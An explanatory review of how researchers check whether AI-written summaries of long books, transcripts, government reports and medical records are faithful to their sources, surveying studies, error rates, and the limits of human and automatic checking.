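# Checking whether AI summaries of long documents are faithful to their sources

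## What it means for a summary to be faithful, and why long sources make it hard to check

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can condense a book, a trial transcript or a government report into a page. People ask for such summaries because they lack the time to read the source document. But to be sure that a summary is right, they have to compare it with the source, which seems to require the reading they hoped to avoid. In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) introduce a model that cites a source sentence for each claim, because users cannot otherwise verify summaries that are plausible but wrong. They consider this inability to verify summaries a critical limitation in government and legal work.

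Researchers call a summary faithful when its source supports everything in it. In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired people to rate summaries of science fiction stories and told them to count as an error any statement that contradicts the story or is "not directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed ...". In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) extended this definition to source documents in general. A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. For example, a report that says repairs began on 3 May and ended on 10 May entails that they took a week, even if it never uses the word "week".

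"Heavily implied" is the imprecise part of the definition, since two careful readers can disagree about how strong an implication has to be. *Averaging Bias* (2026) is stricter. It instructs an automatic checker (a model that judges whether a source supports a claim) to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to mark doubtful sentences as unfaithful. The same summary can therefore score worse under this rule than under the looser wording.

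Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer an informal test, which is to put "according to the source" in front of a sentence and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree. One of their examples is the sentence that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage gives his date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date, in November 1968, but not his age. The age follows from the two dates, so the sentence passes. A harder case is a total running time of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, drawn from a source that lists three films by their separate titles. The sum is right, but a listener has to know already that those films make up the trilogy, and not every listener does.

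### Faithful and true

Faithfulness does not depend on whether the source is correct. If an inquiry report gives the wrong date for a meeting and the summary repeats it, the summary is still faithful.

A summary can also be correct but unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about the Conservative contest to stand for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly put the election in 2016, but the year is unfaithful because nothing in the article supports it. Maynez and colleagues call material from outside the source an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information that is in the source. For example, another model's summary described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor, although the article presents him as Labour's likely candidate.

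"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (2020) argues that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. This view has some merit, since readers may find an added detail, such as a year, useful. But over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study, meaning additions the source doesn't support, were false. Today's models are far stronger than those of 2020, but a reader who has only the source still can't tell good additions from bad ones.

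### What a summary leaves out

A summary can be faithful in every sentence and still mislead by leaving out something important in the source. Wang and colleagues had raters score this separately from correctness, as coverage. Answers that people wrote averaged 94.1 out of 100 for correctness and 88.8 for coverage, while the better of two models averaged 45.4 and 24.3. They attribute the models' relatively higher correctness partly to vagueness, since raters can find little fault with a generic sentence that has few details. Those models are long obsolete, but any summariser can still become more faithful by making fewer specific claims.

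In that study, each summary answered a set question, such as how two peoples in the story related to each other, and that question determined what was relevant. A general summary of a report answers no set question, so whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on its salience, meaning how much it deserves a place in the summary. People who know the source well may disagree about that. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired readers of new novels to judge summaries of them. The readers gave a verdict on each claim, a short statement taken from the summary, and separately wrote free comments on what was missing.

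### Copied wording and new wording

An extractive summary copies wording from the source, while an abstractive summary restates and combines it. Most summaries fall somewhere between, and Krishna and colleagues measure where by calculating the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the source. That share was 54 percent for the abstracts of biomedical articles and 16 percent for the story summaries in *SQuALITY*.

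Copied sentences are easier to check than abstractive ones. A text search finds a copied sentence in seconds, though the reader still has to check its context. An abstractive sentence such as "the council ignored repeated warnings" may rest on four letters, spread over three chapters, that never use the word "warning". Summaries can't always avoid this problem by copying. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that any one sentence of a novel tends to describe something very small, so a string of copied sentences makes a poor account of the plot.

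### How a model summarises a long source

Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. If the source fits in the window, the model can summarise it in one pass.

A model that summarizes a long source in one pass has the whole source available but does not use all of it equally well. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) divided long inputs into sections or separate documents and scored how faithful summaries were to each. For most models, scores were lower for the middle of the input. Changing the position of the most important material made almost no difference with scientific articles of about 6,000 words. With collections of 100 documents, totaling about 88,000 words, GPT-4o's summaries scored 62.7 when the important documents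 came first and 84.6 when they came last. The scores came from an automatic checker that agreed only moderately with human judges, and the models date from 2024, so the exact numbers deserve little weight now. The results are still a reason not to assume that a model has handled page 100 as well as page 1.

The other method is hierarchical merging, which Wu and colleagues developed at OpenAI for a model whose context window held only 2,048 tokens. Software cuts the source into chunks, and the model summarises each one. The software then joins neighbouring summaries, the model summarises the joined text, and the process repeats until one summary is left. In their system, each round of summarising shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten.

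Errors can enter at the first step, because the model sees only a chunk of the source. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and a model that saw only that passage summarised it as a marriage proposal. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the problem is worst for chunks late in a book, because the model summarises them without knowing what came before, especially when the story jumps around in time. Wu's team had tried to reduce the problem by giving the model earlier summaries along with each chunk.

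Merging the summaries causes further problems. The model now works only from the summaries, so if one of them includes a marriage proposal that isn't in the book, the model can't check it against the text. Wu and colleagues found that errors in lower-level summaries compound at higher levels, and their labelers rated whole-book summaries well below those from individual steps. Merging can also lose a major theme, such as resentment between two characters that builds through small details scattered over a book. Each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the theme disappears even though no single step went badly wrong.

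Wan and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-4o on inputs short enough for one pass, and found that merging gave less faithful summaries. That result may not hold for sources too long for the context window. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested merging on court files and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, giving the model passages from the source again at the merging stage. Faithfulness scores generally rose, which suggests that much of the harm comes from merging summaries without referring back to the source. Larger windows have not made the method obsolete. The model that Droste and colleagues built takes up to 100,000 tokens in one pass, but works iteratively through texts of more than two million.

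One advantage of hierarchical merging is that a reader who can see the intermediate summaries can trace an isolated fact from the final summary back to the chunk it came from, which isn't possible with the final summary alone.

### Finding support, and finding none

Suppose a public inquiry into a footbridge collapse publishes a 200-page report, and a model summarizes it in one page. According to the summary, the last inspection took place in March. A reader searches the report for "inspection" and finds on page 61 that an engineer examined the bridge on 14 March. Unless a later page corrects that date, the claim is supported and the reader can stop searching.

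The next claim is that the council had received two complaints about the handrail. Suppose nothing in the report supports it. A search for "complaint" finds no match, but that proves little, because an abstractive summary might use the word for a resident's letter about a loose rail. The reader tries "letter", "rail" and "reported", then starts to read, and after 100 pages still can't tell whether a supporting passage lies ahead. One passage is enough to show that the report supports a claim, but to show that it doesn't, the reader has to cover all 200 pages, unless they find a passage that contradicts the claim first.

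Suppose page 152 records a recommendation by the council's own engineer to close the bridge, and the summary leaves it out. A reader could trace every sentence of the summary to its page, find them all supported, and never learn of the recommendation, because nothing in the summary points to it.

Sometimes a source supports a claim but no single passage proves it. Kim and colleagues asked the readers they hired to back their verdicts with quotations, and some found this hardest for broad claims. One reader could tell at once whether a claim about a book's themes was true but struggled to find a line that proved it. Another said the accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. "The inquiry was critical of the council's management" is a similarly broad claim.

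Researchers face the same obstacle and often design their studies around it. Wang and colleagues judged that a reviewer had to have read the entire story, which takes 20 to 40 minutes for 3,000 to 6,000 words, so they gave the reviewing to writers who had already read it for another task. Kim and colleagues recruited people who had read the novels for pleasure. Because the books were so long, Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness directly and instead studied whether the summaries made sense on their own. In a survey of 162 papers on long summaries, Krishna and colleagues found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of such summaries. The person with the footbridge report is in a worse position than any of these reviewers, because they have not read the report and do not want to.

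### The measures that studies use

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators, the people paid to judge summaries, reach the same verdict on the same item. When agreement is low, a summary's score depends partly on who judged it. When Wang and colleagues had reviewers rank answers, a reviewer's preference between two answers matched the pooled ranking 76 percent of the time. Krishna and colleagues instead use the spread of annotators' scores, where a smaller spread means closer agreement.

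Precision and recall describe how well a person or a program finds errors. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, four of them unfaithful, and a checker flags five claims, three of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here three out of five, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of errors that the checker caught, here three out of four, or 75 percent. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the errors, so Chang and colleagues measured only precision when they tested their annotators' work.

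F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, F1 is 0.67. A checker that flagged all 20 claims would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 20 percent and its F1 only 0.33.

Some studies apply precision and recall to the summary's content. Ou and Lapata compare a model's summary with one that an expert wrote. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports, and recall is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary contains, so omissions lower recall. But a detail that the source supports still lowers precision if the expert left it out.

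Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can make a checker look much better than it is when most claims are faithful. Kim and colleagues tested automatic checkers on 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. A program that passed every claim would have been right 90 percent of the time and caught no errors, so they report a separate F1 score for the unfaithful claims.

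## How often readers find false claims in summaries of books

Someone who has already read a book can judge a summary of it without rereading the book. For *FABLES*, the first large study of how faithful book summaries are, Kim and colleagues hired 14 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and asked which recent books they had read. They then bought electronic copies of 26 of those books, which averaged about 121,000 tokens. Most were romances, fantasies and thrillers from 2023 or early 2024. The exceptions were a history book, *The Wager*, and two novels from 2020 and 2022.

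The books had to be recent because a model may already know a famous one. Its training data probably includes the text of *Pride and Prejudice* and other people's summaries of it, so a good summary of that novel may come from memory and reveal little about how the model handles a text it hasn't seen. Memory can also introduce errors, a problem *FABLES* avoids. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had to summarise Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* from memory, and it drew on the television series instead.

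In February 2024 Kim and colleagues had five models summarise each book by hierarchical merging. Three of the models received the text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo received up to 100,000 tokens at a time and Claude 3 Opus up to 180,000, so a single chunk often contained an entire book. The 130 summaries averaged about 600 tokens each, and GPT-4 split them into 3,158 claims.

Each reader judged all five summaries of a book, in random order and claim by claim, with a searchable copy of the text beside the claims. They had four labels to choose from:

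- faithful, for a claim that accurately reflects the book
- unfaithful, for a claim that misrepresents it
- partial support, for a claim that the book backs up only in part
- can't verify, for a claim that the reader could not settle either way

Choosing a label takes some judgement. Claude 3 Opus's summary of Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* called the novel the first in its series. The reader labelled this claim unfaithful, explaining that the book is the second in the series but doesn't mention its place. Another reader might have chosen "can't verify". The same reader also wrote in a general comment that the summary's claims were factual, so someone could catch an error and still think the summary was accurate.

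### What the readers found

The table shows what percentage of each model's claims received each label. Kim and colleagues round some figures differently in their text, where they report, for example, that 70 percent of Mixtral's claims were faithful.

| Model | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
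| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

The error rate depends on whether partly supported claims count as errors. Such claims contain something that the book doesn't back up, so a strict judge would call them unfaithful. Counting only claims labeled "unfaithful" gives an error rate of 2 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 11 percent for Mixtral. Counting every claim not labeled faithful raises the rates to 9 and 31 percent. By this broader count, an average Claude 3 Opus summary had about two errors among its 23 claims, compared with nearly nine among the 27 or 28 in a Mixtral summary.

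Larger chunks don't obviously explain why Claude 3 Opus did so well. GPT-4 Turbo also received large chunks, and readers labelled more of its claims unfaithful than those of GPT-4, which received only 2,000 tokens at a time.

Kim and colleagues report in their main text that only five of 130 summaries were faithful throughout, but their appendix lists four. In the appendix's count, two were by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one by GPT-4 Turbo and one by Mixtral. None were by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model overall. In the worst summaries, readers found fault with up to two thirds of the claims.

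Two of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 26 summaries were perfect, which is surprising. If each claim had independently had a 71.5 percent chance of being faithful, only about one in 2,200 summaries of 23 claims would have been perfect. Errors must therefore have clustered in some summaries. Some books may have been easier to summarise, or some readers more lenient, but most books had only one reader, so the study can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model's average error rate doesn't reliably predict how many errors any one of its summaries contains.

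### How far to trust these rates

Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers of each book agreed on 91.3 percent of the 115 claims they both judged. Most claims are faithful, though, so readers who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 77 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

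Disagreement between readers matters most for the best model, Claude 3 Opus. Readers disagreed on 9 percent of claims and judged about 9 percent of Claude 3 Opus's claims not fully faithful, so other readers might have given it a noticeably different score. The ranking of the models is more reliable. The same person judged all five summaries of a book, so a strict reader lowered every model's score, and the 22-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral is too large for differences of opinion to explain.

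Individual readers were also consistent. For five books, Kim and colleagues looked for claims in the last summary that meant the same as a claim in the first. They found 46, and readers had given each one the same label as its match in the first summary.

A more serious worry is that readers relied on memory. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* that people who judge from memory can verify only a book's surface content. This criticism doesn't fully apply to *FABLES*, whose readers could search the text. But they were told that they shouldn't need to reread the book for most claims, so they could easily have missed a false detail that fitted their vague recollection. If that happened often, the true error rates were higher than those in the table.

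Other errors had more to do with how the researchers prepared the books. They left in acknowledgements, author biographies and other front and back matter, which affected 19 to 35 percent of the summaries written by four of the five models. One summary emphasized digital-age themes that the book doesn't have, apparently because its last pages listed the author's social media accounts. Claude 3 Opus did not make these mistakes, but for two books it did not merge its partial summaries into a final one because their contents didn't fit together. Its percentages therefore cover 24 books. Removing the front and back matter before asking for a summary might reduce errors.

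### Studies of newer models

All five models are obsolete, so their error rates may not hold for current ones. A brief search found no study in which people who had read the books checked each claim in summaries by 2025 or 2026 models. On an undated page, the UMass Amherst NLP group, which worked on *FABLES*, lists follow-up projects on automatic claim checking and summaries of book series, but no second human study. Expense is one likely reason, since annotating 26 books cost $5,200.

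The nearest successor automates the checking. Deng and colleagues collected 16 novels, most of them published after January 2025, and divided each into passages of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote questions about each passage. Eight models, mostly from 2024, then received the full book and answered each question with a short summary. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with only the passage the question came from, so nobody had to read the book. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of three expert judges more than 90 percent of the time, and that the eight models had the most trouble with fine details.

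Each question can be checked against a single passage because its location in the book is known. This doesn't work for a general summary, where one sentence may draw on ten chapters. So the results show that models lose details in long books, but they don't give an error rate for the kind of summary that readers judged in *FABLES*.

The main evidence from human raters on recent models comes from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. Between March and May 2026, they collected summaries from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each source, three raters saw the five models' summaries and one human summary in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They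 scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. In total, raters judged summaries of 1,820 sources, including 300 extracts from novels.

Raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. These figures measure overall quality across all five kinds of source, rather than the faithfulness of novel summaries. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence.

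On a smaller set of 120 sources, Liu and colleagues also tested other ways of asking for summaries. In one, each model checked its own draft for errors and omissions and revised it. Human summaries still won 64 percent of comparisons on faithfulness, compared with 68 percent under the standard instructions.

### What the raters had read

The ratings for novels can be only as accurate as the raters' knowledge of the source. Liu and colleagues took the novels from *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of extracts made from runs of chapters. The extracts range from about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens and average about 52,000. If the 300 extracts that Liu and colleagues used were typical, three raters reading each one in full would have read about 47 million tokens in total.

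The raters probably did not read the whole source. Liu and colleagues showed them the source beside the six summaries and told them to verify each claim against it, but neither the guidelines nor the description of the procedure includes reading the source through. Liu and colleagues also used the five models as judges, and the instructions for those judges begin with a step to read the source carefully.

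A rater who has read only part of an extract can still compare summaries of it. If five summaries have a character die in a fire and the sixth has her drown, the rater can search for the scene and mark down whichever is wrong. Such comparisons can show which summaries tend to be more faithful, but not how many false claims a summary contains, because a rater who hasn't read the whole extract is likely to accept a plausible claim that no passage supports. A score of 5, defined as every claim being accurate, therefore shows only that such a rater noticed no errors.

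Raters can agree with each other and still miss false claims. Agreement on the faithfulness of the novel summaries was fairly high, at 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. But raters who skim the same source may all miss the same hidden errors while catching the obvious ones. Liu and colleagues also excluded raters whose scores differed too much from the others', which raises agreement.

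The rating scale was looser than a strict test of faithfulness. Raters could check claims about widely accepted general knowledge against outside references such as Wikipedia, so a true claim of this kind could get the top rating even if it wasn't in the source.

The human summaries of the novels complicate the comparison further because models helped produce them. Wei and colleagues had models write a synopsis of each chapter. Annotators read the synopses, picked out the important events and combined them in their own words. When they noticed a conflict, they asked a model to find the relevant passage and corrected the text by hand. An error in a synopsis that conflicted with nothing else could have survived. The main comparison for novels is therefore between a model working alone and a person editing the output of models.

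Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by commissioning new summaries from people who were not allowed to use AI tools. On 24 novel extracts, the original human summaries had scored an average of 0.34 points higher than the models' on faithfulness, and the new ones scored 0.38 points higher. This supports the finding that human summaries are more faithful, though the sample is small. The writers had two hours per extract, enough to read about 18,000 words at the pace of the story readers in *SQuALITY*, who needed 20 minutes for 3,000 words. Reading speeds in Chinese and English aren't directly comparable, but anyone who received one of the longer extracts is unlikely to have read all of it. Yet raters also scored the new summaries 0.45 points higher on informativeness, which is meant to measure whether a summary captures the key information in the source. That lead is hard to explain if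 the writers hadn't finished the source, unless the raters hadn't finished it either.

### Whether summarisation is solved

Liu and colleagues wrote their paper to challenge the view that models now summarise as well as people or better. They trace the most direct statement of that view to a 2023 paper by Pu, Gao and Wan. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* found that people preferred summaries by models to summaries by humans, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Liu and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues, whose judges found model summaries of news broadly comparable to new ones by professional freelancers, and Tam and colleagues, who found models' summaries more consistent with the facts than human ones. The case for the view rests on human preferences, high scores from automatic judges and lower counts of hallucinations.

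Liu and colleagues attribute the earlier preferences to how researchers asked for them. A person who picks an overall favourite may reward smooth prose and overlook missing content. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Liu and colleagues' raters also gave an overall ranking and still put the human summaries first. Perhaps those raters thought harder about content because they had already scored faithfulness and informativeness.

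Their objection to automatic judges is better supported. When they excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries, human summaries led those of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.49 points on faithfulness. When all five models judged every summary, the lead fell to 0.26. The only judge this added for Claude Opus 4.6's summaries was Claude Opus 4.6 itself, so it must have scored them well above the human ones.

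The disagreement about hallucinations is partly about definitions. Earlier studies usually counted anything absent from the source as a hallucination, even if it was true. Liu and colleagues consider this unfair to human writers, who often add correct background. To see how much the definition mattered, they had automatic checkers split the summaries into claims and compare them with the source alone. Human summaries still scored higher on four of the five kinds of source, by about six percentage points. On scientific papers, all five models scored higher than the human writers, who had used outside facts to explain the research to a general audience. The models' summaries were more faithful for someone who needs to know what the paper itself contains.

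On the novels, the automatic checkers found support for 84 percent of the claims in the human summaries and 77 to 79 percent of those in the models' summaries. These scores are useful for comparing summaries within the study, but not for estimating how often current models make false claims about books. Used that way, they would imply that the 2026 models are less faithful than Claude 3 Opus was in *FABLES*. It is more likely that the checkers and the readers applied different standards, or that the checkers missed supporting passages.

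The human lead on faithfulness also appears to be larger for longer sources. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length. In the model judges' scores, humans led by 0.26 points on the shortest third and 0.57 on the longest. Even the longest of these papers is much shorter than a novel, so the earlier finding that models match freelancers on news articles may be weak evidence about books.

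Liu and colleagues ran a small test on a source they knew well, their own paper. They asked each of the five models for an abstract of it and checked every claim against the text. They found eight errors, with at least one in each abstract. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the linguistic analysis used eight metrics when it used seven, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the name of a checking method wrong. GPT-5.4 reported that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 itself had. Five abstracts of one paper are too few to give an error rate, and the researchers had an interest in finding mistakes. But the errors are specific and easy to confirm, and a reader who had seen only the abstracts would have had no reason to suspect any of them.

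## How often summaries of transcripts, reports and medical records are wrong

Outside fiction, most studies in which people check summaries use short sources. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used only interviews and meetings of 800 to 1,200 words, partly because the models tested couldn't take in much more and partly because people would have found longer documents harder to check. Many published error rates for transcripts and records therefore describe texts that take about five minutes to read. Most of the models tested in these studies are also two or three years old.

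### Interviews, meetings and depositions

Tang and colleagues used transcripts of 50 interviews from NPR and CNN and 50 city council meetings. A model proposed three topics for each transcript, and five models from the first half of 2023 each summarized every topic in a few dozen words. Professional linguists checked every sentence of the 1,479 usable summaries against the transcript and explained in writing why they rejected a sentence. They also sorted the topics into main ones and marginal ones that the speakers barely discussed.

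The table shows the percentage of sentences with an error and the percentage of summaries with at least one such sentence. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of the five models.

| Source and topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo, sentences | GPT-3.5 Turbo, summaries | Five-model average, sentences | Five-model average, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, main topics | 8.8 | 22.2 | 17.5 | 37.2 |
| Interviews, marginal topics | 13.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 46.0 |
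| Meetings, main topics | 4.4 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 30.4 |
| Meetings, marginal topics | 9.4 | 19.8 | 27.8 | 43.6 |

Summaries of marginal topics had more errors because most of the models added background knowledge when the transcript had little on the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less. It tended to drift off topic instead, and occasionally it wrote that the document didn't discuss the topic. A summary of what a meeting decided about parking is therefore more likely to contain errors if the meeting hardly touched on parking than if parking was the main item on the agenda.

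Some of the errors are typical of speech, where several people talk and not all of them are stating facts. One summary reported as fact one speaker's opinion that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves. Another said that the current fleet was over budget, when the speakers meant its replacement. A third said that three carmakers planned to cut 300,000 jobs, although the figures in the transcript add up to 100,000.

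The linguists also scored each summary from 0 to 1 on how much of the relevant material it covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.70 on interviews and 0.74 on meetings, so its summaries left out a fair amount even when the transcript was only two pages long and on a single topic.

These verdicts are less reliable than the judges' expertise suggests. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.40 for the linguists' agreement on individual sentences. Even with training and a short transcript to check against, they often disagreed about which sentences were wrong.

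Legal transcripts are much longer. A deposition, the record of a witness's sworn testimony before a trial, often runs to hundreds of pages. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise nine depositions that averaged about 3,760 lines each. They were building a checking tool for lawyers and report no error rate. In their example of the kind of error that worries them, a summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million, but the passage it cited contained that figure without mentioning life insurance. A lawyer who looked up the citation and saw the figure could easily have accepted the claim.

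### Government reports and inquiry submissions

Lee and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each sentence of summaries written by nine models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The source texts came from nine datasets and included US government reports, and the longest had 10,462 words. To measure coverage, models listed the key facts in each text, people confirmed that these facts were correct and important, and other annotators marked which of them could be inferred from the summary.

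The results for "long" written texts combine government reports with biomedical articles and science fiction stories. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of these texts, 98.1 percent of sentences were faithful, but the summaries covered only 45 percent of the key facts. For Claude 2.1, the figures were 99.3 percent and 32 percent. On short written texts, such as news stories, GPT-4 Turbo's sentences were about as faithful, at 97.3 percent, but its summaries covered 79.3 percent of the key facts.

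Summaries of longer written texts covered fewer of the key facts but were about as faithful as summaries of shorter ones. For conversations, both coverage and faithfulness fell with length. GPT-4 Turbo's share of faithful sentences fell from 99.0 percent on short conversations to 92.6 percent on long ones, and its coverage of key facts fell from 76.3 to 64.5 percent. Some of the lost coverage may be unavoidable, because summaries are limited in length and the long texts had about 14 candidate key facts each, compared with about eight in the short ones. Lee and colleagues count every key fact equally, though they acknowledge that some matter more than others, so a coverage score of 45 percent doesn't show whether a summary left out the least important facts or the report's main finding.

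Lee and colleagues wanted difficult material, so they picked texts for which an automatic checker had found an error in at least one model's summary. This makes the error rate in their faithfulness figures higher than a random selection would give. But the help given to the crowd workers may have lowered it. They saw the source with the most relevant sentences highlighted, along with the checker's verdict and reasons. In a trial, this help raised their agreement from 0.28 to 0.63, but people who read the same hint tend to agree whether or not it is right. The workers did sometimes disagree with the checker, rejecting 19 percent of the errors it flagged and finding errors in 2.6 percent of the sentences it passed.

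One comparison suggests that the biases did not distort the figures badly. Lee and colleagues took their interviews and meetings from the same two datasets as Tang and colleagues, and both teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and colleagues found errors in 6.2 percent of the model's sentences, between the 4.4 and 8.8 percent that the linguists found on main topics.

A trial in Australia tested a task closer to office work. In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, had Amazon Web Services test Meta's Llama2-70B on public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model had to summarise the parts that concerned ASIC and give page references. Five ASIC employees scored its summaries and some written by colleagues, labelled only A and B. They read the original submissions before scoring,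 according to Landymore's *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees*. The human summaries received 61 of 75 points and the model's received 35, as Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports.

The points cover several qualities at once, so they can't be turned into an error rate. The assessors' comments are more informative, and *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising public submissions* (interest.co.nz) quotes several from the trial report. For one submission, the model added analysis that wasn't in the document, while the human summary just noted that there were no references to ASIC. For another, it listed recommendations from an attachment as the submission's own. It also missed a passage about ASIC under the heading "corporate regulator", and it opened one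 summary with a minor recommendation about government procurement that was not the focus of the submission or the inquiry.

ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the model's work was bland but not misleading, but Amazon Web Services found misleading information in some of the summaries, according to Information Age's account of its draft report. The blinding was imperfect, since three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected AI was involved. The trial is also poor evidence about what current models can do, because Llama2-70B was not a strong model even then and the team had spent only a week adjusting it and its instructions. The assessors did, however, judge the summaries as potential users, and they thought the summaries could create more work than they saved because someone would have to check the facts.

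### Medical records

The most detailed medical study comes from the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (both June 2023 versions) write discharge summaries from the notes on 100 patients. The median length was about 800 words for the notes and 235 for GPT-4's summaries. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the full note, section by section, and resolved disagreements by consensus, with a senior physician deciding if necessary.

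They counted inaccuracies, which get something wrong that the note has right, separately from hallucinations, which here means only additions from outside the note. They also counted omissions of information that they considered relevant. These are the percentages of summaries with at least one error of each kind:

| Model | Inaccuracy | Hallucination | Omission | No error of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
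| GPT-4 | 10 | 42 | 47 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 64 | 50 | 10 |

The hallucination rate for GPT-4 is partly due to how the notes in the study were prepared. The hospital had removed identifying details to protect patients, and the software it used sometimes removed other words too. GPT-4 filled in these gaps. In one summary it wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues categorised, 15 were of this type, and a hospital that ran the model on complete notes would not see them. Lee and colleagues found the same behaviour in booking conversations. When they replaced details such as phone numbers and addresses with labels, all six models they tested became less faithful, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

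Most of the other hallucinations can't be explained this way. In 27 of the 48, the model made up follow-up care or advice, such as an appointment with a rheumatologist that nobody had arranged or a list of symptoms that should bring the patient back. Its instructions were not to add any information. Discharge summaries normally include such details, which is probably why the model added them. A few of these additions may still be due to the removed words, since a reviewer could only confirm that the advice was missing from what remained of the note.

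The omissions included a cut on the patient's left side, a heart murmur and a concern about a Tylenol overdose. A senior physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the point at which permanent harm becomes possible. One was the invented stroke, and the other two were omissions of an emergency stroke alert and an eye pressure reading.

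Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool that hospitals were beginning to adopt. It is part of Epic's records software and summarises the notes a physician selects. The version in the study used the March 2023 release of GPT-4. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried it on recent patient records and wrote optional comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and found 46 about missing information and five about hallucinated or erroneous information.

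*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites these numbers as 46 omissions and five hallucinations in 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted only what physicians chose to mention, and the physicians were not asked to check every statement or to read all the notes before commenting. The counts are therefore best read as minimums, rather than as evidence that 31 percent of the summaries had omissions and 3 percent had hallucinations.

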